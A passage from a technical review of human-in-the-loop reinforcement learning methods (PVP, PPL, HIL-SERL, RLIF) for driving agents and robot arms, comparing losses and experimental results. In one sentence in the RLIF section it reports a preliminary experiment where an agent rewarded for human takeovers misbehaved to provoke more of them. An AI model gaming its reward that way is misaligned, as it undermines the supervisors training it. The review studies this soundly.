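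These squares limit how far the values can go. The CQL part alone pushes the two values apart with the same force however far apart they are. With the squares, the push on the value of the person's action weakens as that value approaches +1 and reverses beyond it. The same happens at −1 for the overridden action.

In ordinary CQL, the rewards also help to anchor the values, but PVP has none. Consider a long stretch of human driving in which the agent has learned to choose the same actions as the person. If PVP's loss had no squares, training would minimise −2q + [q − y]² for each of the person's actions, which gives

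q = y + 1

This has the same result as giving the person's action a reward of 1. With y = 0.99q, the value rises to 100, as in the failed reward scheme. The value of an overridden action that the car never carries out can fall without limit. With the squared terms, the values settle at about 0.99 for the person's action and −1 for the overridden one.

This may explain why HACO needed a cost for interventions and PVP did not. In HACO's loss, each human step adds 0.5 to the value, so a longer takeover can be worth more, whereas in PVP the value levels off. This explanation comes only from comparing the two losses. Peng and colleagues did not test it by adding the cost to PVP, or by removing only the squares from the loss of an agent trained without the cost.

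Peng and colleagues tested the original CQL adjustment within PVP, and the agent drove much worse. Its proxy values became far larger, and the values of the agent's actions were hard to tell apart from those of the actions the car carried out. They also attribute jerky driving to unbounded values. People using a gamepad tend to push the stick all the way, and if the values of these extreme actions keep rising, the agent quickly learns to steer and brake to the limit.

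CQL's guarantee does not apply to PVP, because the guarantee concerns a policy's true value, meaning the reward the policy would actually collect, and PVP has no reward. Proxy values are useful only for comparing actions, so a proxy value of 0.8 does not predict how well a drive will go.

### An agent that is easy to supervise

Reinforcement learning agents usually take some random actions to discover better ones. HACO's agent draws each action at random from a range, and standard DQN sometimes takes a completely random action. PVP removes this randomness during training. The TD3 version always takes the single action its policy outputs, and the DQN version always picks the action with the highest Q value.

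Peng and colleagues chose a deterministic policy mainly to help the people supervising. A car that constantly twitches is tiring to watch. People who supervised a random version of PVP said the car swerved so often that they found it hard to respond when it suddenly headed for the roadside. A steadier car gives supervisors more warning, and they correct what the policy has learned rather than random movements.

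Without random actions, the agent has fewer ways to discover something new by itself, though the person makes up for much of this. In one of the grid games, the agent has to find a door, open it and walk through to the next room. An agent that explores randomly may take a very long time to do this, while a person can show it how. But PVP then depends heavily on the person to demonstrate anything the agent would not otherwise try.

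### What PVP assumes about the person

PVP requires a person who can do the task, which rules out controlling every joint of a legged robot by hand. Sometimes the task can be split so that the person only has to demonstrate part of it. Peng and colleagues also used PVP to train a controller that steers a legged robot while a separate policy moves its legs, so the person only needs to be able to steer.

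PVP also assumes that the person acts well. It labels every human action in a takeover +1, even a clumsy one, and the overridden action −1, even if it was better. *Q-OIL* found that real corrections are often far from optimal. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that poor demonstrations damage learning, and suggest adding a penalty for clearly bad outcomes to the training environment. That would help with crashes, but would also bring back some of the hand-written rewards that PVP was meant to avoid.

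Even good demonstrations can conflict. The published code, metadriverse's *pvp*, includes advice for people whose training fails in the grid games, where the agent has no memory and sees only a seven-by-seven square of cells around it. The advice's writer always moves anticlockwise around the room until reaching the door. Someone who went left one time and right the next, from places that look the same to the agent, could label each direction +1 once and −1 once. Both values would then settle near 0, giving the agent no reason to prefer either direction. A driver who passes some cones on the left and others on the right could cause the same problem.

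The person also has to watch throughout training. Peng and colleagues propose reducing this burden by letting the agent train on stored experience in the background or ask for help when it is uncertain. Asking for help would make part of the person's involvement passive instead of active.

PVP assumes that the person approves of any action they don't correct. Its losses rely on this assumption less than IWR does, because an uncorrected step gets no label of its own and its value depends on what follows. But if the person looks away while the car runs a red light, nothing lowers the value of that action, and high values from later steps can propagate back to it. Peng and colleagues derive an upper limit on how often unwanted actions occur during training, which depends on how often the person misses one.

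It is also harder to interpret a lack of intervention in driving than in the grid games. The function I(s, aₙ) represents a person who sees the agent's proposed action before deciding whether to override it. In the grid games, the screen shows the proposed action, and the person presses a key to approve it or chooses a different one. A car that acts ten times a second leaves no time for this, so the person can only react to how the car moves. If a driver does nothing for a tenth of a second, the action may have been fine, or the driver may not yet have noticed what the car is doing.

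## How well has proxy value propagation worked with real people?

In 2023, Peng and colleagues tested PVP with five university students, who taught agents in several grid games, two driving simulators and the video game Grand Theft Auto V (GTA V). The students were 20 to 30 years old, had driving licences and had played video games. Each practised until they had succeeded at least ten times. The researchers then randomised the order of tasks and methods so that no method would benefit from the students' growing skill.

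The students knew the goal of each task and how the simulator measured success. The researchers encouraged them to take over whenever the car seemed in danger, broke a traffic rule or did something they would not have done. The agents acted alone in the tests.

### Driving in MetaDrive

The main test used MetaDrive, the simulator from the HACO experiments, again with 50 scenes for training and 50 others for testing. The students drove with a keyboard. PVP trained for 40,000 steps, a little over an hour at ten steps a second. The human driver was in control for 14,600 of those steps, or about 24 minutes.

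| Method | Training steps | Steps under human control | Crashes in training | Success when driving alone | Crashes per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 40,000 | 14,600 | 77 | 85.7% | 0.90 |
| HACO | 40,000 | 19,200 | 130 | 13.9% | 1.65 |
| IWR | 45,000 | 35,800 | 52 | 46.5% | 1.46 |
| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 39,000 | 56 | 4.5% | 1.98 |
| TD3 with reward | 1,000,000 | 0 | about 1,740 | 70% | 0.47 |
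| SAC with reward | 1,000,000 | 0 | about 2,760 | 82% | 0.73 |
| Human driver | – | 30,000 | 39 | 97% | 0.39 |

Among ordinary reinforcement learning methods, TD3 is the most useful comparison, because the driving version of PVP is built on it. PVP succeeded in a larger share of test drives than TD3, after training with a twenty-fifth of the experience and less than a twentieth of the crashes. However, it crashed almost twice as often per test drive. A drive counts as a success if the car reaches its destination, even if it collides with something on the way. The simulator also counts a crash at every step with a collision, so one long scrape may count several times.

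PVP needed far less human driving than the two cloning methods, IWR and HG-DAgger, in which the person was in control for more than three quarters of the training. That much human control probably explains why those methods had fewer training crashes than PVP. On their project page, Peng and colleagues credit PVP with fewer safety violations during training, which is true compared with HACO and reinforcement learning but not with IWR or HG-DAgger.

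HACO's low score is surprising, because it had reached 83 per cent in its own experiment after only 30,000 steps. SAC has the same success rate in both papers, so a harder test is an unlikely explanation. The controls account for some of the difference, as results with three devices show:

| Device | PVP: success | PVP: human steps | HACO: success | HACO: human steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | 85.7% | 14,600 | 13.9% | 19,200 |
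| Gamepad | 92.0% | 7,400 | 0% | 28,400 |
| Steering wheel | 80.8% | 10,300 | 35.5% | 21,200 |

PVP worked with all three devices, including the gamepad, whose extreme inputs seem to have ruined HACO's training. But even with a steering wheel, HACO did less than half as well as it had with one in the original HACO experiment. The same method, from largely the same research group, can evidently give very different results depending on the people, the details of the code or luck.

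Most of the human experiments had few repeats. Peng and colleagues give a spread only where they repeated an experiment. They report one of about 4 percentage points for PVP with a keyboard but none for HACO, IWR and HG-DAgger, which probably had one run each. They also tested many saved versions of each agent and reported the best one, which makes every method look better than it would in practice, particularly if its performance fluctuates during training. Still, PVP's lead of almost 40 points over IWR is too large for this choice alone to explain.

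### CARLA, GTA V and grid games

In CARLA, the students used a steering wheel and the agent learned from an overhead image. After 24,000 steps, 6,600 of them under human control, PVP completed 73 per cent of its routes and covered 92 per cent of the distance on average. IWR completed 60 per cent, HG-DAgger 47 per cent and HACO 40 per cent. TD3 never completed a route, even after a million steps.

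PVP's lead over the other human-taught methods is much less certain here than in MetaDrive. The scores are all close to multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 test drives per agent. If so, PVP beat IWR by two drives. IWR also needed slightly less human control, at 5,700 steps. Training and testing used the same town, so the result does not show how well the agent would drive elsewhere.

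The GTA V agent trained for 20,000 steps in 16 minutes. The person was in control for 1,200 of those steps, or about 40 seconds of game time at 30 steps a second. TD3 needed 300,000 steps to perform similarly. The researchers trained the agents in two scenes, with straight roads, turns and moderate traffic, and tested them in a third.

Peng and colleagues tested the DQN version of PVP on the grid games, which come from the MiniGrid collection. In the main game, the two-room one with a door, PVP learned to reach the destination and ordinary DQN did not. PVP also learned faster than DQN in an easier game with one empty room and a harder one with four rooms. DQN was the only method they compared with PVP in these games, so the results show that having a teacher helps, but not whether PVP learns from one better than other methods do.

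### Which parts of the method mattered

The researchers also trained agents with parts of PVP removed or changed, again with real people:

| Version | Simulator | Human steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete PVP | MetaDrive | 14,600 | 85.7% |
| No TD loss | MetaDrive | 13,500 | 22.0% |
| Environment reward added | MetaDrive | 12,800 | 75.5% |
| Complete PVP | CARLA | 6,600 | 73% |
| No balanced buffers | CARLA | 2,800 | 33% |
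| No agent data | CARLA | 4,200 | 33% |
| Stochastic policy | CARLA | 12,300 | 20% |
| Environment reward added | CARLA | 4,400 | 47% |
| Ordinary CQL loss | CARLA | 8,000 | 27% |

The results for the altered versions are reported without a measure of spread, so small differences between them mean little. The clearest result came from removing the TD loss. The Q network then learned only from the labels at takeovers, and success fell by almost three quarters, although the person gave nearly as much help. In CARLA, the researchers kept the TD loss but removed the agent's own steps, and success fell by more than half. Both results support PVP's use of the steps where a person does not intervene.

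The evidence that balanced buffers help is weaker. Success fell to 33 per cent without them, but the person was also in control for less than half as many steps. The agent therefore had fewer corrections to learn from, which may explain part of the drop.

The stochastic version, which chose its actions partly at random, needed almost twice as much human control and did worst. To make the policy stochastic, the researchers had to build PVP on SAC instead of TD3, so randomness was not the only change. Removing randomness is evidently not enough to make a method work, since HACO's success rate fell from 40 to 20 per cent when they did so.

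Adding a reward made PVP less successful. Peng and colleagues suggest that the reward did not match what people wanted, but its scale may also be to blame. MetaDrive's reward includes about 1 for every metre of progress, so a car that advances a metre per step on a long drive has a return near 100 with a discount factor of 0.99, whereas the label pulls the value of the person's action towards 1. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, warn that mixing reward with proxy values throughout training can destabilise learning. The reward did have one benefit in MetaDrive, reducing training crashes from 77 to 30.

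### How the students felt about teaching

After training an agent with each method, the students scored it from 1 to 5 on three questions. Compliance measured how well the agent followed their intentions, and performance measured how quickly and well it seemed to learn. Despite the name, a higher "stress" score means the person felt more relaxed.

| Average score | PVP | IWR | HACO | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
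| Compliance | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Performance | 4.8 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| "Stress" (higher is more relaxed) | 4.7 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The students found PVP much more relaxing than HACO. This fits the recorded drives, in which PVP's agents drove more smoothly. They found PVP and IWR about equally relaxing, with a gap of 0.2 that is smaller than the usual variation between answers. With only five people, some of the other gaps are probably also within that variation.

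### Training real robots in 15 minutes

All of these experiments were in simulation. Peng, Liu and Zhou then tested PVP4Real, the version that adds a behaviour cloning loss, on real robots.

They first tested the new version, PVP4Real, in MetaDrive with a simulated expert, which let them run every experiment eight times. The expert was a network that had trained for 20 million steps and succeeded in about 80 per cent of drives. It took over by the same rule as the expert in EGPO. Within 40,000 steps, PVP4Real completed more of the task than EIL and HACO with less help from the expert. It also needed less help than the original PVP.

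With eight runs, luck is a less likely explanation for the results than in the human experiments, but a network that judges each action separately is a poor model of a person. *Q-OIL* ranked six learning methods using simulated experts, and an expert that watched for stalled progress matched the ranking from real people better than one that judged single actions.

The real robots were a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a four-wheeled delivery robot from Coco Robotics. A person supervised them and could take over with a joystick at any time. In one task, the delivery robot had to drive along a corridor 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide without hitting obstacles or people, using only colour and depth images. In the other, each robot had to follow a person around an empty car park, staying about four metres away. An existing program located the person in the camera image, so the policy only had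 to learn how to move.

Each training run lasted 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision. With delays from the hardware and computing, this took less than 15 minutes. The policies started from scratch, with no training in simulation. For comparison, the researchers trained a behaviour cloning policy on about 2,000 steps of human demonstrations. They then tested each skill 20 times:

| Robot and task | Skill | PVP4Real | Behaviour cloning |
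|---|---|---|---|
| Coco, corridor | Moving straight | 100% | 25% |
| | Avoiding fixed obstacles | 85% | 50% |
| | Avoiding a walking person | 90% | 45% |
| | Emergency stop | 100% | 60% |
| Coco, following | Straight line | 100% | 100% |
| | Left curve | 80% | 60% |
| | Right curve | 100% | 60% |
| | Sudden stop | 85% | 45% |
| Go2, following | Straight line | 100% | 80% |
| | Left curve | 100% | 60% |
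| | Right curve | 100% | 100% |
| | Sharp turn | 100% | 0% |
| | Sudden stop | 100% | 80% |

The sharp turn illustrates distribution shift. The person being followed turned at a right angle, which had never happened in training, and the robot had to turn quickly to keep them in view. The cloned policy had seen few examples of what to do after losing sight of someone. With PVP4Real, the robot had made such mistakes during training and the human supervisor had corrected them. In the corridor, the cloned policy often got stuck facing a wall, for much the same reason.

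These results are impressive for seven minutes of teaching, and they show that the approach can cope with noisy cameras and delayed controls. But 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14 per cent, which would be far too high for a robot working among people. The trials also measure only how reliably a trained robot acts, so we can't tell from them how often another person would succeed in training one.

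Behaviour cloning was the only other method tested on the robots. HG-DAgger would also have collected corrections for the robot's own mistakes, and might have learned the sharp turn from them. The trials therefore do not show how much of the improvement came from proxy values, how much from the cloning loss, and how much simply from letting a person intervene.

### Tests by other researchers

The closest thing to an independent replication comes from Tianjin University. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained PVP in MetaDrive with a person at a steering wheel, using 20 training scenes and ten test scenes. Over three runs of 50,000 steps, with about 15,700 under human control, PVP averaged 80 per cent success, almost exactly what Peng and colleagues had found with a steering wheel. The group's other paper, on confidence-guided collaboration, reports 81 per cent,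 but both papers give the same average reward for PVP to two decimal places, so they probably describe the same runs.

The other methods came closer to PVP's success rate in Tianjin than in the 2023 experiments. IWR reached 70 per cent, 10 points below PVP, and HG-DAgger reached 30 per cent. But PVP was still safer and needed less human effort. IWR and HG-DAgger each used more than twice as much human data, including 30,000 steps recorded in advance, and IWR's agents had 4 crashes per test drive, compared with 0.65 for PVP.

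The Tianjin researchers also built their own version of PVP, called H-DSAC, which predicts a range of possible values for each action instead of a single Q value. It had about half as many crashes per test drive as PVP and reached 83 per cent success, though the difference in success rate could easily be due to chance. H-DSAC uses a stochastic policy, so random actions need not harm this kind of learning as badly as the CARLA experiment suggested.

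They then used H-DSAC to train a real vehicle on campus roads, among pedestrians, cyclists and other traffic. The vehicle received processed distance measurements rather than raw images, and a human operator could override it at any time. Training took 100,000 steps, which the researchers say took about two hours, although at ten steps a second it would take nearly three. Takeovers became less frequent, increased when the researchers introduced more complex traffic after about 50,000 steps, and then declined again. By 80,000 steps, the vehicle could complete the training route without help, and it later drove a second route that it had not trained on. The experiment shows that such training is possible on a real road, but Li and colleagues describe several successful manoeuvres without giving a success rate or number of test drives, so it is unclear how reliable the trained vehicle is.

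PVP did much worse with less experienced teachers. For *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan recruited students who could use a keyboard but knew little or nothing about MetaDrive. They also added random delays to the controls and sometimes sped up the simulation, to imitate the difficulties of remote driving. Over three runs of 20,000 steps, PVP averaged a 17 per cent success rate, with about six crashes per test drive. The researchers' own method, AGSA, which uses a separate program to decide when to ask for help, reached 40 per cent.

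The training was half as long as in the 2023 experiments, so the poor results cannot be blamed entirely on inexperienced teachers and awkward controls. The study is also not entirely independent, because Xue had earlier written a paper with several of PVP's developers. Still, it suggests that PVP's best results depend on practised people with responsive controls. Participants rated their anxiety while teaching with PVP at 3.5 out of 5, where a higher score means more anxiety, and the concentration it required at 4.5.

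The group that developed proxy value propagation (PVP) has since developed methods that learn faster. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) found that PVP learned more slowly than their new method in three environments.

Xue and colleagues include the time a person spends watching when they count human effort. By this count, PVP required human involvement for all 20,000 steps and AGSA for 7,900, and each keyboard run in the 2023 experiments took 40,000 steps of a student's attention instead of 14,600.

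## Can one intervention teach the agent about several future states?

One way to reduce this effort is to learn more from each correction. PVP labels actions only in states where the person was driving. Predictive Preference Learning (PPL), by Cai and colleagues, also applies each correction to several states that the agent would have reached if nobody had stepped in. It shows the person where the agent is heading, so that they can take over before anything goes wrong. Like PVP, PPL is reward-free, but it trains the policy directly, without Q values.

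### Forecasting the next second

In MetaDrive, PPL works in blocks of ten steps, or one second. At the start of each block, the agent proposes an action and the program predicts where the car would go if the agent repeated that action ten times. The predicted path appears on the screen as a row of dots, green if the path is safe and red if it leads to a collision. The person then decides whether to take over.

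In the earlier example, the car drifts towards a traffic cone. The forecast's red dots reach the cone while the car is still up to a second away, so the person can steer left early.

Early takeovers are safer, but they leave a gap in the training data. The car never gets close to the cone, so the person never demonstrates what to do there. But the agent may well end up there when it drives alone. PPL uses the predicted states to fill this gap.

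### From one correction to five comparisons

At each step under human control, the program stores the current state s and the person's action a_h for cloning. It also samples the action aₙ that the agent would have taken and predicts the next L states that would follow from it, where L is called the preference horizon. The program then records that the person prefers a_h to aₙ in the current state and in each of the L predicted states.

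Suppose the person steers left at −0.6 while the agent would have steered right at 0.3. With L = 4, the value used in MetaDrive, this one step produces five records. They contain the same two actions but different states, ranging from the car's real position to its predicted position 0.4 seconds later. A ten-step takeover produces 50 records. Nobody asks the person what they would do in the predicted states, so the program copies the correction.

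The policy π is trained on two losses, which the program adds together:

preference loss = −log σ(β [log π(a_h | s̃) − log π(aₙ | s̃)]), averaged over the preference records

cloning loss = −log π(a_h | s), averaged over the steps the person drove

Here s̃ is the state in the record, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The preference loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss for comparing clips, but it uses the policy's log-probabilities instead of reward totals, so PPL needs no reward model.

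This loss comes from machine translation. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on pairs of translations to teach it to avoid good but slightly flawed ones. They simplified an earlier method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs a second, reference model for comparison, and added a cloning term to keep the model close to the preferred translations.

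To work out the loss for one record, suppose the agent's steering in that state follows a bell curve centred on 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The person's angle of −0.6 is then three standard deviations from the centre, and its log-probability is 4.5 lower than that of the agent's angle. The loss is −log σ(0.1 × −4.5) = −log 0.39 = 0.94. It changes as follows if training moves the centre of the curve to the left:

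| Centre of the agent's steering | Log-probability of a_h minus that of aₙ | Preference loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (the agent's original action) | −4.5 | 0.94 |
| −0.15 (halfway) | 0 | 0.69 |
| −0.6 (the person's action) | 4.5 | 0.49 |
| −0.9 (further left than the person) | 7.5 | 0.39 |

The loss keeps falling after the policy has moved past the person's action, because it only compares how likely the two actions are. PVP has a similar weakness, which PVP4Real addressed with a cloning loss. In PPL, if both losses applied to the same state, the steering would settle at about −0.63. The predicted states have no cloning examples, so PPL relies on the network to generalize from similar states.

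### How far ahead to copy a correction

A correction that suits the car's present position may not suit a later one. Steering gently to the left is enough when the cone is a second away, but the car may also have to brake when it is much closer. If L is too small, the records miss many of the risky states, but if it is too large, they contain corrections that the person would not have made in the later states.

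Cai and colleagues express this trade-off as an upper bound on how far the agent's expected return, J(πₙ), can fall short of the person's, J(π_h):

J(π_h) − J(πₙ) ≤ U / (1 − γ) × [√((ε + 4(βM + log 2) δ_pref) / 2β + βM² / 8) + 2δ_dist]

These returns use the true task reward, which the agent never sees. The bound contains three kinds of error:

- δ_dist is the difference between the states the agent visits and the states in the preference records.
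- δ_pref is the difference between the recorded pairs of actions and the pairs that the person and the agent would really have produced in those states.
- ε is how much higher the agent's preference loss is than the loss the person's own policy would have.

U is the largest difference in Q value between two actions in the same state, assuming the person drives afterwards. M limits how much the log-probabilities of two actions can differ. In words, the agent will do nearly as well as the person if the records cover the states it visits, the copied corrections suit those states, and training has fitted the records well. A longer horizon should reduce δ_dist but increase δ_pref.

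The bound is too loose for calculating L. Under the same assumptions, no policy can fall short of the person by more than U / (1 − γ). With β = 0.1, a δ_pref of only 0.08 pushes the bound above that limit, even if every other error is zero. A longer horizon also may not reduce δ_dist, because the forecast repeats one action and a real agent may switch to another.

Cai and colleagues therefore chose L by experiment. In MetaDrive, success rose as L went from 2 to 4, then levelled off and eventually fell. With L between 3 and 5, PPL did better after 10,000 steps than PVP did after 15,000. They also used L = 4 when a robot arm wiped a table and L = 6 when it placed a metal ring over a peg. A new task would probably need its own search for L, which is easy with a simulated expert but not with a person.

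### Tests with people and simulated experts

Five university students trained agents in MetaDrive, with much the same background and practice as those in the 2023 experiments with PVP. Each method trained for 10,000 steps, which took 12 minutes with PPL. The agents then drove alone on roads they had not seen:

| Method | Steps under human control | Success | Average share of route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
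| PPL | 2,900 | 76% | 90% |
| PVP | 4,900 | 46% | 71% |
| ThriftyDAgger (the agent asks for help) | 3,200 | 45% | 62% |
| IWR | 5,200 | 23% | 62% |
| HACO | 6,300 | 11% | 45% |
| EIL | 6,900 | 1% | 40% |

PPL leads PVP by 30 percentage points, and the spread between runs was only 7 or 8 points for each method. PPL also needed about 40 per cent less human driving, as Cai and colleagues state on their project page. But this comparison used 10,000 training steps, a quarter of what PVP received in 2023, when it succeeded in more than 80 per cent of drives. The new results therefore show that PPL learns faster early on, but they don't show that it drives better after longer training.

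In the robot-arm tasks, run in the simulator Robosuite, networks trained for 20 million steps took the place of the human expert. They took over from the agent when the predicted reward for the coming steps was too low. In the table-wiping task, PPL reached 80 per cent success after 2,000 steps, only 200 of them under expert control. PVP reached 58 per cent with twice the training and 2,300 expert steps. The ring task was much harder, and even the expert succeeded in only 60 per cent of attempts. PPL reached 51 per cent and PVP 35 per cent, but PPL needed almost as many expert steps as PVP, 48,000 compared with 49,000.

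Cai and colleagues also used a simulated expert in MetaDrive to test the parts of PPL separately, again with 10,000 steps of training:

| Version | Steps under expert control | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Complete PPL | 1,800 | 81% |
| Cloning loss only | 2,000 | 42% |
| Preference loss only | 5,800 | 4% |
| Corrections cloned in the predicted states, with no comparison | 1,900 | 36% |
| Random action in place of the person's | 2,200 | 45% |
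| Random action in place of the agent's | 2,300 | 38% |

The preference loss alone was almost useless, probably because nothing stopped the policy from moving past the expert's actions. The result in the fourth row is more surprising, since those agents received the same corrections in the same predicted states as complete PPL. But cloning treats the copied correction as the right action, whereas a comparison only requires it to be better than the action the agent proposed. The weaker claim is much more likely to be true when the correction comes from a slightly different state.

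The choice of preference loss also matters. DPO matched PPL's loss at 80 per cent, but it needed a reference policy cloned from 10,000 steps of expert driving. Two other preference losses developed for language models, IPO and SLiC-HF, reached 35 and 32 per cent, which is worse than cloning alone.

### What PPL needs from the forecast and the person

In most of these experiments, the forecast came from running the simulator ten steps ahead, which no real robot can do. Cai and colleagues therefore also tried a simple model of a car's motion that treated all other traffic as stationary. The success rate fell only from 81 to 78 per cent, so a rough forecast can be enough for driving when it covers such a short time.

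PPL still did better than the other methods when random noise was added to the predicted states, with noise up to a quarter of the size of the state in driving and table wiping, and up to an eighth in the ring task. Random noise does not test for the more systematic errors that real forecasts can also make, such as always predicting that the car ahead will stay where it is.

PPL also assumes that the person knows the best correction and performs it accurately. This matters more than in ordinary cloning because, with L = 4, one bad correction produces five bad comparisons as well as a bad example to clone. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices stepped in earlier than experts but often guided the robot to badly chosen points, which led to detours. On their project page, Cai and colleagues describe PPL as robust to imperfect experts and noisy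 forecasts, but their paper's robustness analysis covers only the forecast and the horizon.

### Is it the display or the learning rule?

PPL changes both what the person sees and how the agent learns, so either could explain its lead over PVP. The simulated experiments help to separate the two. In MetaDrive, the simulated expert used the same forecast to decide when to take over, whichever method was learning. PPL still reached 80 per cent after 6,000 steps, while PVP reached 56 per cent after 10,000. The increase from 42 to 81 per cent when the preference loss was added to the cloning loss must also come from the learning rule.

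However, a simulated expert doesn't get distracted or misjudge a drift, so tests with one cannot show how much the forecast display helps a person. Cai and colleagues report no human trials of PPL without the forecast. They argue that the forecast makes supervision less demanding, which is plausible, but they did not measure this.

The display could help simply by making people act sooner, since late corrections show the agent how to escape from serious trouble but not how to avoid it. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on equally large sets of corrections from a simulated expert. The average reward was 4,165 when the expert took over promptly and 3,343 when it took over late.

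The most direct evidence comes from a real robot arm. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the operator a headset that draws the gripper's planned path in the space around the robot. Their method, PHIL, compares the 30 actions the robot planned with the 30 it carried out, mostly under the operator's control. Both sequences start from the same real state, so PHIL does not copy corrections into predicted states. The display needs no simulator because the policy already outputs a series of gripper positions.

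Jiang and colleagues tested the display and the learning rule separately on four tasks, including folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer. Each version learned from five episodes with corrections and then made 25 attempts per task. These are the average success rates over the four tasks, compared with 16 per cent before any corrections:

| Learning rule | Corrections without the display | Corrections with the display | Two episodes with it, three without |
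|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning (HG-DAgger) | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| Preference (PHIL) | 31% | 54% | 12% |

Neither change made a clear difference alone, since gaps of 3 or 6 points could easily be due to chance. Together they raised success by 17 points. Even with cloning, the display also reduced unnecessary recovery movements, such as backing away when nothing had gone wrong. In 120 successful attempts, robots trained without it made 214 of these movements, compared with 21 for robots trained with it.

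The last column suggests that preference learning can do badly when the data mix both kinds of corrections. There, cloning did almost as well as the best version of PHIL, while PHIL itself did worse than the robot had done before any corrections. Jiang and colleagues do not explain this, and each result depends on only five episodes of corrections. But people who supervise a robot for long periods will probably step in sometimes early and sometimes late, even with a display, so their corrections may look more like this mixture than like the separated sets.

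## What is gained by combining interventions with a task reward?

PVP and PPL are reward-free, so their agents have only the person's behaviour to aim for. If the person pushes a plug into a socket slowly and at a slight angle, the agent learns to do the same. This matters more for robot arms than for simulated cars, because people are usually clumsier when steering an arm by remote control than when using their own hands. A reward for completing the task gives the agent a goal that doesn't depend on the person's skill.

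Most of the methods below use a sparse reward, meaning one given only at the end of a successful attempt. An untrained arm would hardly ever earn it by chance, but if a person steers the arm to its first successes, the reward becomes useful much sooner.

### Corrections as ordinary experience

The most direct way to combine interventions with a task reward is to put the person's corrections in the replay buffer and leave the rest to reinforcement learning. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this on real robot arms with a system called HIL-SERL, described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*.

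An operator first moves the arm by remote control for about five minutes to collect roughly 200 examples of a finished task and 1,000 of an unfinished one. A network learns from these to tell the two apart, usually with more than 95 per cent accuracy, and this success detector supplies the reward. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. During training, the operator watches the arm and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or is about to go wrong.

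HIL-SERL stores demonstrations in one replay buffer, the agent's own steps in a second, and corrections in both. Each training batch takes half its steps from each buffer, much as in PVP. PVP's loss also favours the person's action over the overridden one, but HIL-SERL has no such term. Its agent learns which actions lead to success through ordinary TD learning, and can drop the person's action once it finds a better one.

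Discounting also gives the agent a reason to work faster than the person. An imitation policy took an average of 8.3 seconds to insert a memory card into a motherboard, and HIL-SERL took 4.8. If the arm takes ten actions a second, success is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, then at the start of an attempt, success after 8.3 seconds is worth 0.43 and success after 4.8 seconds is worth 0.62.

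For most tasks, the imitation policy came from HG-DAgger, with the same number of attempts and a similar number of interventions:

| Task | Training time | Success: HG-DAgger | Success: HIL-SERL | Time per attempt: HG-DAgger | Time per attempt: HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
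| Pressing a cable into a clip | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Fitting a car dashboard part (two arms) | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 h | 79% | 100% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Fitting a timing belt (two arms) | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

Across 12 separately trained skills, the imitation policies had an average success rate of 49.7 per cent, while HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials of each skill. Its true failure rate could still be up to about 3 per cent per skill, but it was far more reliable than anything in the PVP4Real experiments.

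To see how much the corrections contributed, Luo and colleagues removed them from three tasks and gave the agent 200 demonstrations instead. Success fell to 48 per cent for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard, but stayed at 100 per cent for flipping an object in a pan. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the agent never succeeded at any of the three. When someone forced a gripper open halfway through the dashboard task, the fully trained arms picked the part up again and carried on.

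Other groups have had much less success with HIL-SERL in short training runs. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on five other real tasks, where it succeeded in 0 to 17 per cent of attempts. HG-DAgger, which learns without a reward, did better on all five, succeeding in 5 to 87 per cent. A success reward can help an agent outperform its teacher, but the agent first needs enough practice to work out which actions earned the reward.

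### Treating a takeover as a penalty

A person's corrections may be poor even if the person takes over at the right moments. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, therefore built a method that learns from the timing of interventions and never imitates the corrections. It uses no task reward, so it is reward-free in the same sense as PVP, but it turns each takeover into a reward of its own:

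r = −1 for the agent's last step before a takeover, and 0 for every other step

When the car drifts towards the traffic cone and the person takes over after 90 steps, the 90th step receives −1. With a discount factor of 0.99, TD learning gives the 80th step a value of about −0.90, provided the same drift and takeover would follow. The person's steps go into the replay buffer with a reward of 0. The agent can learn from them where an action leads, but nothing in the loss trains it to copy them. This is almost the reverse of the scheme that failed in Peng and colleagues' preliminary experiment, where human control earned +1 and the agent misbehaved to get more of it.

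Luo and colleagues argue that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. For example, a safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment. Penalizing the car whenever the driver intervenes teaches it not to get so close.

They formalise the argument by giving the person two policies. One, π_exp, is how the person acts, and the other, π_ref, is the standard by which the person judges the agent. V is the expected return of a policy, and V* is the best return possible:

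RLIF: V* − V(agent) ≤ min[V* − V(π_ref), V* − V(π_exp)] + δε / (1 − γ)

DAgger: V* − V(agent) ≤ [V* − V(π_exp)] + δε / (1 − γ)

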